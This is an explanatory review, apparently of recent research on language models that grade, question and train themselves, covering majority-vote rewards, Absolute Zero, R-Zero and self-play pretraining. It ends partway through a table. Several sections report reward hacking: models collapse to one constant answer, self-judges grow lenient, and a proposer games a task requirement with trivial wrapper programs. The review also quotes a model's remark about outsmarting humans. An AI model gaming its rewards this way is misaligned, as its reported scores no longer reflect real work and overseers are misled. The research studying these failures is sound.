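The simplest way for a model to grade itself is to take a vote among its own answers. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question whose correct answer is 12. Four of them say 12, two say 10, and the others say 8, 9, 15 and 24. The majority-vote method treats the most common answer as correct, so the four 12s get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the average reward, 0.4, from each answer's reward. Each 12 ends up with +0.6 and becomes more probable, while each other answer ends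 up with −0.4 and becomes less probable.

Only 40% of the model's attempts gave 12, but the vote was right because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong answers tend to differ. But on a second question, three answers might be right while five share the same mistake, and the vote then rewards the mistake. On a third, nine of the ten might be right. Across the three questions, 16 of the 30 answers are right (53%), while the vote is right on two of the three questions (67%).

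The generation-verification gap is how much more accurate a model is when it chooses among several of its own answers than when it writes just one. While the gap is positive, the model can learn from the vote. Once all its answers to a question agree, it learns nothing more from that question, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this reward to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics. At each step the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 questions. They ran the loop separately on three sets of problems and tested the model on mathematics contests that were in none of them. For comparison, they trained the same model with the true answers.

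At its best, the vote-trained model was about twice as accurate as the starting model with each of the three training sets. With two of them, it matched a model trained on true answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The peak was roughly three-quarters of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every question, with a few unrelated words around it.

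The training reward jumped just as test accuracy collapsed. The vote rewards agreement, so a model that gives the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that such a collapse is to be expected whenever repeating one answer is easier to learn than the mathematics.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel turning against friction. But it had learned to give 0 as its final answer, and it did so on both questions, earning full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

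Collapse is common but not universal. In the same experiments, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved stably with majority votes. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own words led to collapse in every setting. Training before the loop made a large difference. Llama-3.2-3B gained a good deal from majority votes after the researchers had trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions that showed the reasoning. Training on solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

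Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse, at least within their training runs:

- Stop early. A small set of questions with known answers, just 1% of the training data, was enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
- Fix the votes. The starting model votes once on every question, and training uses those answers throughout, so the model can't raise its reward by changing what the majority says.
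- Use easier questions. Training on the easiest third of DAPO gave about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with true answers. The researchers could pick these questions without an answer key, by choosing those on which the model's attempts agreed most.

The third remedy may only delay the problem. The reward on the easy questions soon settled near 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, whether useful or harmful.

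### Why wrong votes can still help

TTRL, an earlier method that also used majority votes, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on a standard mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%. This gain is surprising because a vote can only return the answer that the model already prefers, which could be expected to make wrong preferences stronger. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the gain by looking at whole batches of questions.

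Each training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the total to the model's weights. At usual batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own update. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many other wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

Suppose a batch has 400 questions, and training on the true answer to each would move the weights one unit in the same direction, for a total of 400. Suppose also that 100 of the votes are wrong, and each adds an error of one unit. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and their sum has a length of about √100 = 10, but if they all point the same way, the length is 100. Larger batches shrink the error relative to the correct update only in the first case.

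To test this, Wilson and colleagues took answers from five models and calculated how training on votes and training on true answers would each change the weights. After they corrected for the random choice of questions in the batch, the two changes had the same direction to within measurement error. Reversing 20% of the true grades at random did not alter the direction either. But when they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the cosine between the new direction and the true one fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When they reversed about 30% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly the wrong way.

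Training with votes could even correct a model's wrong majority answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in the MATH-500 test. After 20 steps of training with votes on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Training on true answers still worked better than training on votes. Over the same 20 steps, the accuracy of majority answers on the whole test rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors in successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A model that answers 0 to everything is an extreme case of errors that all point the same way. These runs were far shorter than the ones that collapsed, so the two sets of results are compatible.

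The two teams seem to disagree about fixing the votes in advance. Shafayat and colleagues reached similar accuracy with fixed votes, while Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the change that true answers would have made. The first team measured accuracy after long training and the second measured individual updates, so settling the question would require long runs with fixed and fresh votes on the same model.

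### Models that judge their own writing

Voting works only when answers can match exactly, which essays almost never do. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues instead had a model write several responses to a request and score them, then trained it to prefer the high-scoring ones. The trained model wrote and scored the responses for the next round. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a loop may amplify the model's biases. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of recursive self-improvement, list self-rewarding models that exploit their own judging as a recurring failure.

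Training changes the judge along with the writer. Suppose the first model gives its own responses an average of 6 out of 10, and the second gives its own an average of 8. If the second model would give the first model's responses 7.5, then most of the two-point rise comes from more lenient scoring. Having one judge score both sets removes this drift, but not the judge's existing biases, such as favoring long responses.

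A bias of that kind is a shared error in Wilson and colleagues' sense, because it affects every question in the same way. They tested a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer, and found a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction. Larger batches would not remove even this small deviation. Rewarding length alone gave a cosine of −0.42. These measurements used mathematics questions, which have true answers, so nobody can measure the deviation this way for essays.

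In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried MASS, a more elaborate kind of self-judging, on open-ended research tasks. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, plays every role in a four-step cycle.

1. Plan. The model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, with each copy's job, the order of work and the information each must hand back.
2. Compare. The team does the task, and the model judges whether the result beats the best one so far. Its comments guide the next plan.
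3. Select. The model carries out the best plan several times and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs.
4. Train. The researchers fine-tune the model on records of the best runs, with the plan removed, so that it learns to organise such work without being told how.

Training used eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. A stronger outside model measured progress by comparing results on three other tasks, and its judgments were kept out of the loop. Over two cycles, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 53.9% to 69.9%. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93% and it found good plans faster, although it had trained only on doing the tasks. These last two gains are a sign of recursive improvement, since planning and judging produce the next round of training data.

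The outside judge makes these results more convincing than a rise in the model's own scores, but they cover only three tasks, and two cycles are too few to reveal a plateau. The outside judge is also a language model, so it may share some of the trained model's preferences. On four public research benchmarks, Lee and colleagues report scores per output token 1.2 to 1.6 times as high. A model can improve on that measure by writing less as well as by doing better work.

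### Why a loop with a reliable judge also levels off

Removing the faults in the judge would not make improvement endless. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, studied a loop in which a model attempts n questions, an outside checker keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on those. They proved a lower limit on its accuracy after each round. Leaving out a small allowance for chance, it is:

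next accuracy ≥ 1 − γ − K / √(n × x)

Here x is the current accuracy, so n × x is roughly the number of correct answers available for training. γ is the share of questions on which the model does much worse than its average, and K is a constant that is larger when training can choose between more models. A better model produces more correct answers, which help train a still better one. But each additional answer helps less than the one before because of the square root, and the guarantee can never exceed 1 − γ.

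Suppose γ is 0.05 and K/√n is 0.3. If the model starts at 20% accuracy, its guaranteed accuracy rises to 28%, 38%, 46%, 51%, 53% and 54% over successive rounds, then levels off. If it starts at 10%, the formula guarantees almost nothing, because there are too few correct answers to learn from. If it starts at 70%, the formula guarantees only 59% after one round, so the model might get worse. These figures are guaranteed minimums, and a real model may do better.

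Experiments show a similar pattern. The figures below are the percentages of questions answered correctly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on easy questions from DeepMind Mathematics.

| Test | Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 38.6 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 43.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 18.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
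| DeepMind Mathematics | Qwen3-32B | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

Each model improved on the test that was moderately difficult for it and ended with a slightly lower score on the one that was too hard or too easy. Results also depended on the number of questions. With 600 questions per round, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% on GSM8K after three rounds, but with 2,400 it rose to 30.7%.

The theory also predicts that moving from easy to hard questions helps most when the steps in difficulty are moderate. On addition and subtraction problems with several numbers, a curriculum that kept some questions of every level in each round beat a fixed mixture by 17 points, while one that switched completely from easy to medium to hard beat the fixed mixture by 11.

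### Self-grading compared with an answer key

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model loses by grading itself. They used logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Puzzles with more people are harder, and a program can generate any number of puzzles with known solutions.

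The model, Gemma 3 4B, wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. It then trained to prefer solutions it had consistently accepted over those it had consistently rejected. For comparison, an "oracle" graded the solutions with the answer key. Some versions trained only on puzzles with two or three people, while others continued to puzzles with four or five.

| Grader, 2–3 people | Grader, 4–5 people | Accuracy, 2–8 people | Accuracy, 6–8 people |
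|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Model | No training | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Model | Model | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Oracle | No training | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Oracle | Model | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Model | Oracle | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Oracle | Oracle | 53.3% | 28.2% |

Self-grading produced much of the possible gain but left a gap of 8.5 points. The answer key mattered most on the harder puzzles. A model that graded itself on the easy puzzles and used the key only afterwards did as well as one that used the key throughout. This suggests that a limited supply of true answers is best used on problems near the edge of a model's ability, though the result covers only one model and one kind of puzzle. The gap may be slightly larger than reported, because the results that involve self-grading are the best of several settings for how consistent the model's judgments had to be.

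Repeating the self-graded round on the easy puzzles gave diminishing returns, with scores of 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after one, two and three rounds. Letting models revise solutions they had rejected helped larger models more. With revision, Gemma 3 12B went from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with the answer key but no revision. The 1B model gained nothing from revision and often changed correct solutions into wrong ones. On ordinary mathematics, the gains were small even for the 4B model, which rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500.

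### New ability or more reliable ability

A model's accuracy can rise because it solves problems it could not solve before, or because it more reliably solves problems it used to get right only sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its pass@1 is 16%, but its pass@64 is about 86%, because with 64 attempts it almost always solves A and solves B 73% of the time. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, while its pass@64 has fallen to 50%. The model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve B.

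Several results suggest that self-graded training mostly has this kind of effect, often called sharpening. Qi and colleagues found that pass@1 improved while pass@32 hardly changed. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that even models trained with true answers fell behind their base models when both had many attempts. But another team argued in 2025 that long enough training does add ability. Rahman and colleagues also found that pass@k usually rose along with pass@1. For example, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only eight problems raised its single-attempt accuracy on an olympiad test by 13.7 points and its pass@16 by 5.8. However, that training used true answers, and 16 attempts may be too few to reveal what the base model could already do.

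Chance alone can make a model appear to gain abilities. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice with no further training, allowing 128 attempts at each problem. The model failed every attempt at 25 contest problems in the first test, then solved 7 of them in the second. By a common definition, this counts as a 28% expansion of its abilities, although the model had not changed.

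To get a firmer baseline, they pooled 1,408 attempts per problem from the untrained model and selected the 22 problems it had solved at most five times. Three forms of self-training improved results on between 0 and 2 of these problems, while training on solutions from a stronger model improved results on between 8 and 11. The gains from the stronger model's solutions show that the test could detect such improvements, so the failure of self-training is informative. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

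After self-training, roughly 90 to 100 of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved, compared with 8 for a model that had not trained at all. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning on majority votes, all three runs eventually collapsed, at different times.

The evidence so far therefore suggests that short self-graded training sharpens abilities the model already has, but whether longer training with true answers adds new ones is still disputed. Pass@k can't settle the dispute alone, because one success in many attempts may be a lucky guess. The contest problems in *Phantom Gains* have whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 75% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,408 attempts. The distinction between sharpening and new ability also matters less in practice than it may seem.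 A model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it every other time has gained no ability by the strictest definition. But for anyone without an answer key to pick out the one success, the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve before.

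## Absolute Zero: a model that writes and solves its own coding tasks

Models that grade themselves don't need an answer key, but in most experiments with such models, people still supplied the questions. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both wrote and solved its training tasks. The tasks are built around short Python programs, so a computer can check the answers by running code.

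### Three kinds of task from one program

The model plays two roles under different instructions: a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the odd numbers in a list, together with the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Python runs the program and returns 9. The solver may then face any of three tasks:

- Predict the output. The solver sees the program and the input, and must answer 9.
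- Find an input. The solver sees the program and the output 9. Any list whose odd numbers add up to 9 is correct, such as [9] or [2, 9], and Python checks the answer by running the program on it.
- Write the program. The solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description from the proposer. Python tests the solver's program on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

Each round of training has five steps.

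1. Propose. The model sees six earlier tasks and writes a different one. For program-writing tasks, it instead takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Filter. Python runs the program. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden module such as the random number generator, or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. Rate. The solver attempts the task eight times, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward.
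4. Solve. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer costs it 0.5 and a badly formatted one costs 1.
5. Update. Reinforcement learning adjusts the shared weights for both roles, comparing each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task.

The solver's reward is grounded, meaning it comes from a check outside the model. If all eight attempts give the same wrong output, none of them is rewarded.

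### Rewarding tasks that are hard but possible

The proposer receives a learnability reward, which favours tasks that the solver solves sometimes but not always. If s is the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed, the reward is 0 when s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise. The table compares this reward with p(1 − p), the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues used to choose worlds for robots.

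| Successful attempts | Proposer's reward | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but it is highest for a task that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out, for a similar reward, that the small number of attempts makes it risky for the proposer to aim for such hard tasks. The proposer gets nothing when all eight attempts fail, so if the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest when p is about 0.26. The average reward for a task with a 1% chance of success would be only about 0.07.

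The same paper argues that, in both Absolute Zero and the paper's own system, a clever enough proposer could keep the solver at the success rate that earns the highest reward with tasks that teach it nothing useful. The reward measures only how often the solver succeeds, on the assumption that it learns something as a result.

R-Zero, a later question-writing loop, uses a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports that with such a reward, Absolute Zero's final validation accuracy was 2% lower than with its original reward.

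### How much the models improved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, all written by people. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
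| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

Larger coding-specialised models gained more, which Zhao and colleagues take as a promising sign for further scaling, but the trend comes entirely from mathematics. On coding, the 14B model gained slightly less than the 3B model. The 14B coding model also started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B one, so it had more room to improve. Among the ordinary Qwen models, the gain rose only from 7.0 to 8.0 points. On tests similar to the training tasks, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving.

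Absolute Zero's best-known result is that its 7B coding model scored 50.4 overall, beating models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. The best of those, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 problems and scored 48.6. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary 7B model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that starting point. With Llama, training on 8,500 human-written mathematics problems also beat Absolute Zero, 20.5 to 19.2. When both methods started from the coding model, however, training on 22,000 coding problems reached 44.3 at best, well below Absolute Zero's 50.4.

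The overall score also favours a model that does fairly well at both subjects. In mathematics alone, the best 7B version scored 39.1, while three of the four models trained on human-written mathematics scored between 41.6 and 45.8. In coding it led by 0.3 points, too small a gap to mean much when each model gives one answer per problem. On balance, training on self-written tasks worked about as well as training on human-written sets of moderate size, and its gains transferred unusually well from coding to mathematics.

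Training the proposer helped less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the ordinary 7B model scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 with both roles trained. So the learnability reward accounts for perhaps 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained. Variety mattered more, as the score fell to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier tasks and to 43.3 when the solver practised only predicting outputs.

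Chae and colleagues tested the same two models on 800 output-prediction tasks from different stages of training, so that the solver's own improvement would not affect the comparison, and found that later tasks were harder. But the outputs also became less varied during training, and pass@k showed the familiar pattern of sharpening, although the starting models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant.

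### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that nobody gave the loop any training questions or answers. The abstract of the conference version of *Absolute Zero* puts it more carefully, as the absence of "external human or distillation data". People still contributed a good deal:

- Pretraining. The Qwen and Llama models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, including how to write Python.
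- The kinds of task. The researchers chose all three, and the model could not add a fourth.
- The instructions. Hand-written prompts ask the proposer for problems that need long, multi-step reasoning, and suggest ingredients such as trees, recursion and dynamic programming.
- The filter, including its list of forbidden modules.

The researchers also supplied one example program, which returns its input, but they say the loop could start without it. In another run, they started with problems from the LeetCode programming site. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended lower.

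Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that pretraining is the most important of these contributions. On their account, the proposer and solver both draw on the knowledge in the same pretrained weights, so a loop can produce more data without giving the model more to learn, and many such loops soon level off. Running code gives the model results it could not have predicted, so the loop can still teach it to reason about programs, but running self-written programs cannot reveal facts about the outside world. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that such systems seek new information, for example from documents.

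They also cite Absolute Zero, saying its proposer tends to write trivial programs that return their input, but Zhao and colleagues report a narrower problem. In one variant, Zhao and colleagues required new programs to build on old ones, hoping that difficulty would accumulate. The model often wrote a program f that called an old program g and returned the result unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). This met the requirement without making the task harder, and the researchers dropped the variant.

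A model trained without human data still needs supervision. While inventing a puzzle, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The proposer is instructed to write a hard puzzle that tests someone's intelligence, so the remark is weak evidence of any wider aim, but Zhao and colleagues reasonably flag it as something to watch.

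### What happens without the filter

Absolute Zero combines a strict filter with a grounded reward, so its results can't show which of them keeps training stable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately while training Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the outputs of programs it wrote itself. The filter admitted a task to the training pool only if its program ran and gave the same output twice; without the filter, any readable task could enter.

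The solver had either a grounded reward, based on Python's output, or a self-consistency reward, a graded version of the majority-vote reward. The self-consistency reward for an answer is the share of the solver's 16 answers that match it. If 12 answers are 9 and the other 4 are 15, each 9 gets 12/16 = 0.75 and each 15 gets 0.25, whatever the correct output is. The proposer received more reward when the solver failed, with failure measured against either Python's output (a grounded proposer) or the output the proposer had given.

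Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language that the model had not seen in pretraining. The language has 15 operators, such as ADD, MAX and "if–then–else", and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. The last two columns give accuracy on test tasks.

| Proposer judged by | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
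|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Python or interpreter | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Python or interpreter | Self-consistency | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claim | Self-consistency | On | 67% | 60% |
| Python or interpreter | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claim | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Python or interpreter | Self-consistency | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
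| Its own claim | Self-consistency | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the solver learned with the filter on and collapsed without it, under every reward tested. The self-consistency reward did nearly as well as the true answers when the filter was on. Without the filter, even a solver trained on true answers ended up far worse than it began.

Training collapsed in two ways. With the self-consistency reward, the solver learned to give consistent but wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked this with the gap between the self-consistency reward and true accuracy. A solver that writes the same wrong answer 16 times has a reward of 1 and an accuracy of 0, so its gap is 1. Without the filter, the gap rose to nearly 1 within about 200 steps. Bad tasks earned the highest rewards once the solver had settled on a shared answer, so the reward did not limit the damage they did.

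With the grounded reward, the training pool filled with programs that have no single right answer. Their output might depend on a random internal ordering or on how Python displays decimals, so matching it was partly luck. The proposer's reward may have made this worse. Pu and colleagues define it as 1 minus the solver's success rate, without Absolute Zero's exception for tasks the solver never solves, so a program with an unpredictable output would get the maximum reward.

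The artificial language can't produce such programs, and the grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy in it without the filter. This qualifies the researchers' conclusion that no reward is enough without a filter, because a grounded reward did prevent collapse where every task had a definite answer, though it brought no clear improvement. The gains with the filter were also modest in this language. The test had 150 expressions, so each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, and the fall to 18% is much more certain than the rise to between 60% and 63%.

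The other half of their conclusion, that a strict filter is enough under any reward, probably doesn't extend far beyond these tasks. The filter runs each program to check that it works, so the runs with self-consistency rewards still relied on an outside check. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, majority-vote training collapsed even though all the mathematics problems had definite answers. Filtering out ambiguous tasks removes one cause of collapse, but a solver can still learn to answer well-posed questions consistently without answering them correctly.

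The researchers were surprised that, when the solver used the self-consistency reward and the filter was off, the Python runs collapsed faster with a grounded proposer than without one. They suggest that the grounded proposer wrote cleaner tasks, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer. That is plausible, but in the artificial language, the run with a grounded proposer ended at a higher accuracy (38%) than the run without one (18%). Each combination has only one reported result, so the effect needs repeating before anyone designs around it.

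### An early warning in the training data

Pu and colleagues also loosened the filter gradually. At a leak rate of 0.05, for example, each task that failed the check still had a 5% chance of entering the pool. These runs used the self-consistency reward and judged the proposer by its own claims.

| Leak rate | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Training gap 0.16; output-prediction accuracy 67.4% |
| 0.05 | Training gap 0.44; output-prediction accuracy 66.8% |
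| 0.20 | Output-prediction accuracy 65.1% |
| 0.40 | Output-prediction accuracy 0.4%; broader average 32.9%, against 31.3% before training |
| 0.70 | Broader average 30.5%, against 31.6% before training |

The gap on the training data nearly tripled at a leak rate of 0.05, while accuracy on the validation tasks hardly changed. Accuracy at predicting outputs collapsed between leak rates of 0.20 and 0.40. Even at 0.40, a broader average that included other kinds of task was still slightly above its starting value, so anyone who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. The training gap was the earliest warning, but calculating it requires the true outputs, so anyone running a loop without a verifier would see only the rising reward.

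Starting with a strict filter and relaxing it later did not help. In one run, the researchers kept the leak rate at 0 for 150 steps and then raised it to 0.05. Its accuracy stayed close to that of a strictly filtered run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strictly filtered run. A constant leak of 0.05 did almost no harm to accuracy, so either the timing of the leak matters or runs vary considerably by chance.

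A strict filter prevented collapse, but learning still plateaued. In the run with grounded rewards for both roles, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored tasks until about step 440, when it stagnated. In the strictly filtered run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool late in training. Letting in faulty tasks did not prolong learning, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

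### Starting from random weights

All these models had learned from human text before self-play began, which makes it hard to tell what self-play itself contributed. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two small networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs. The learner sees only each program's output and is trained to predict it one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

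The programming language has a minimal set of simple instructions that move along a tape of numbers, change them, repeat steps and print results. Given enough time and memory, it could express any computation. Every sequence of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error. Programs can also read random numbers, so a reward for outputs that are hard to predict would fail because the generator could just print random bytes.

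Cowsik and colleagues instead reward outputs that would push the learner further along the path on which it is already improving. They compare the learner's current weights, θ_now, with its weights halfway through training so far, θ_past:

reward = | Σ (gradient × step size × (θ_past − θ_now)) |

The sum runs over all the weights. The gradient measures how changing each weight would affect the learner's error on this output, and the step size comes from the training algorithm. Suppose the learner has two weights and all step sizes are 1. Since the halfway point, the first weight has moved by 3 and the second has not moved. An output with a gradient of 2 on the first weight earns 2 × 3 = 6. Random bytes might have a gradient of 2 on only the second weight, so they would earn 0. An output the learner already predicts perfectly has almost no gradient, so it earns almost nothing.

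The test was whether the learner got better at predicting data of kinds it had never trained on, including web text, photographs, speech, music, DNA and computer code. It did, and its error fell along a smooth curve as computing increased:

error = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that more computing can't lower, and A and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about 25% of the error above the floor. Earlier studies of models trained directly on text found values between 0.048 and 0.099. But α describes only how fast the error falls towards the floor, and the floor is higher for a model that has never seen text, so a similar or larger α does not mean similar skill. In one comparison of small models, the self-play learner needed 5.3 bits to encode each byte of web text, compared with 7.75 for a model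 trained on randomly chosen programs in the same language and 8 for blind guessing.

Random programs also scaled much more slowly, so choosing programs to suit the learner helped. Learners trained on a hand-designed alternative, text from randomly generated grammars, did better on natural text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

The researchers also used something close to a swap test to check whether the generator had improved. They collected programs from the generator up to different points in its training, then trained learners from scratch on each collection with the same budget. Learners whose collections included programs from later stages were better at predicting text, audio and images. By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers and other familiar sequences, while none of 164 million randomly chosen programs printed Fibonacci numbers.

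This is the cleanest evidence so far that a loop can produce useful training material without starting from human examples, but the experiment was small. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters and could look back over only about 4,000 bytes. The researchers also used errors on web text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate, though they never trained the learner on this natural data. The learner can pick up general patterns, such as copying and repetition, but not the vocabulary of English or the capital of France.

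Self-play could still be useful as preparation for ordinary training. A model of 24 million parameters that started from self-play weights finished training on audio after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million from random weights. On images, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. But the difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end, and these figures leave out the self-play itself, for which the researchers allowed about 34 billion tokens per run. Cowsik and colleagues treat self-play as a one-time step, since many later models can start from the same weights, but at these savings it would take roughly 200 such models to save 34 billion tokens.

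## R-Zero: a question-writing loop that declined after early gains

Absolute Zero's tasks all involve programs, because its rewards come from running code. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried a loop with no outside check. They trained two copies of a language model, one (the proposer) to write mathematics questions and the other (the solver) to answer them. The solver's majority vote on each question served as the answer key. The models improved for up to three rounds and then got worse, and several teams have since tried to find out why.

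### How the loop works

Each iteration has three stages.

1. Train the proposer. For five training steps, the proposer writes questions and the solver, whose weights stay fixed, answers each one ten times. The proposer earns more when the answers disagree.
2. Build a training set. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 of the ten answers match the label.
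3. Train the solver. For 15 steps, the solver practises on the questions that remain, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The proposer's reward has two parts. If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the uncertainty reward is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

The first part of the reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do. The second part is a repetition penalty. The system groups questions in a batch that share many word sequences, then subtracts the fraction of the batch in a question's group from the first part of that question's reward. If the result is negative, the reward is 0.

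Suppose the proposer asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, so the correct answer is 33 + 20 − 2 × 6 = 41. Of the solver's ten answers, six are 41, three are 47 (from subtracting the 6 only once) and one is 53. Then p is 0.6 and the uncertainty reward is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If this question is one of 10 with similar wording in the batch of 100, the penalty is 0.1 and the proposer's reward is 0.7. Six is between 3 and 7, so the question enters the training set with the label 41.

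If six answers had been 47 and three had been 41, the rewards and the filter would have worked the same way, but the solver would have trained on the wrong answer, 47. Huang and colleagues justify aiming for 1/2 with a theoretical result that a solver has most to learn from questions it gets right half the time. But that result depends on how often the solver is right, and R-Zero can measure only how often the solver's answers agree with each other.

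### Gains over three iterations

Huang and colleagues tested the solvers on seven mathematics benchmarks not used in training. The table shows average scores after three iterations. The third column is for solvers trained on questions from an untrained proposer.

| Starting model | Before | Untrained proposer | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
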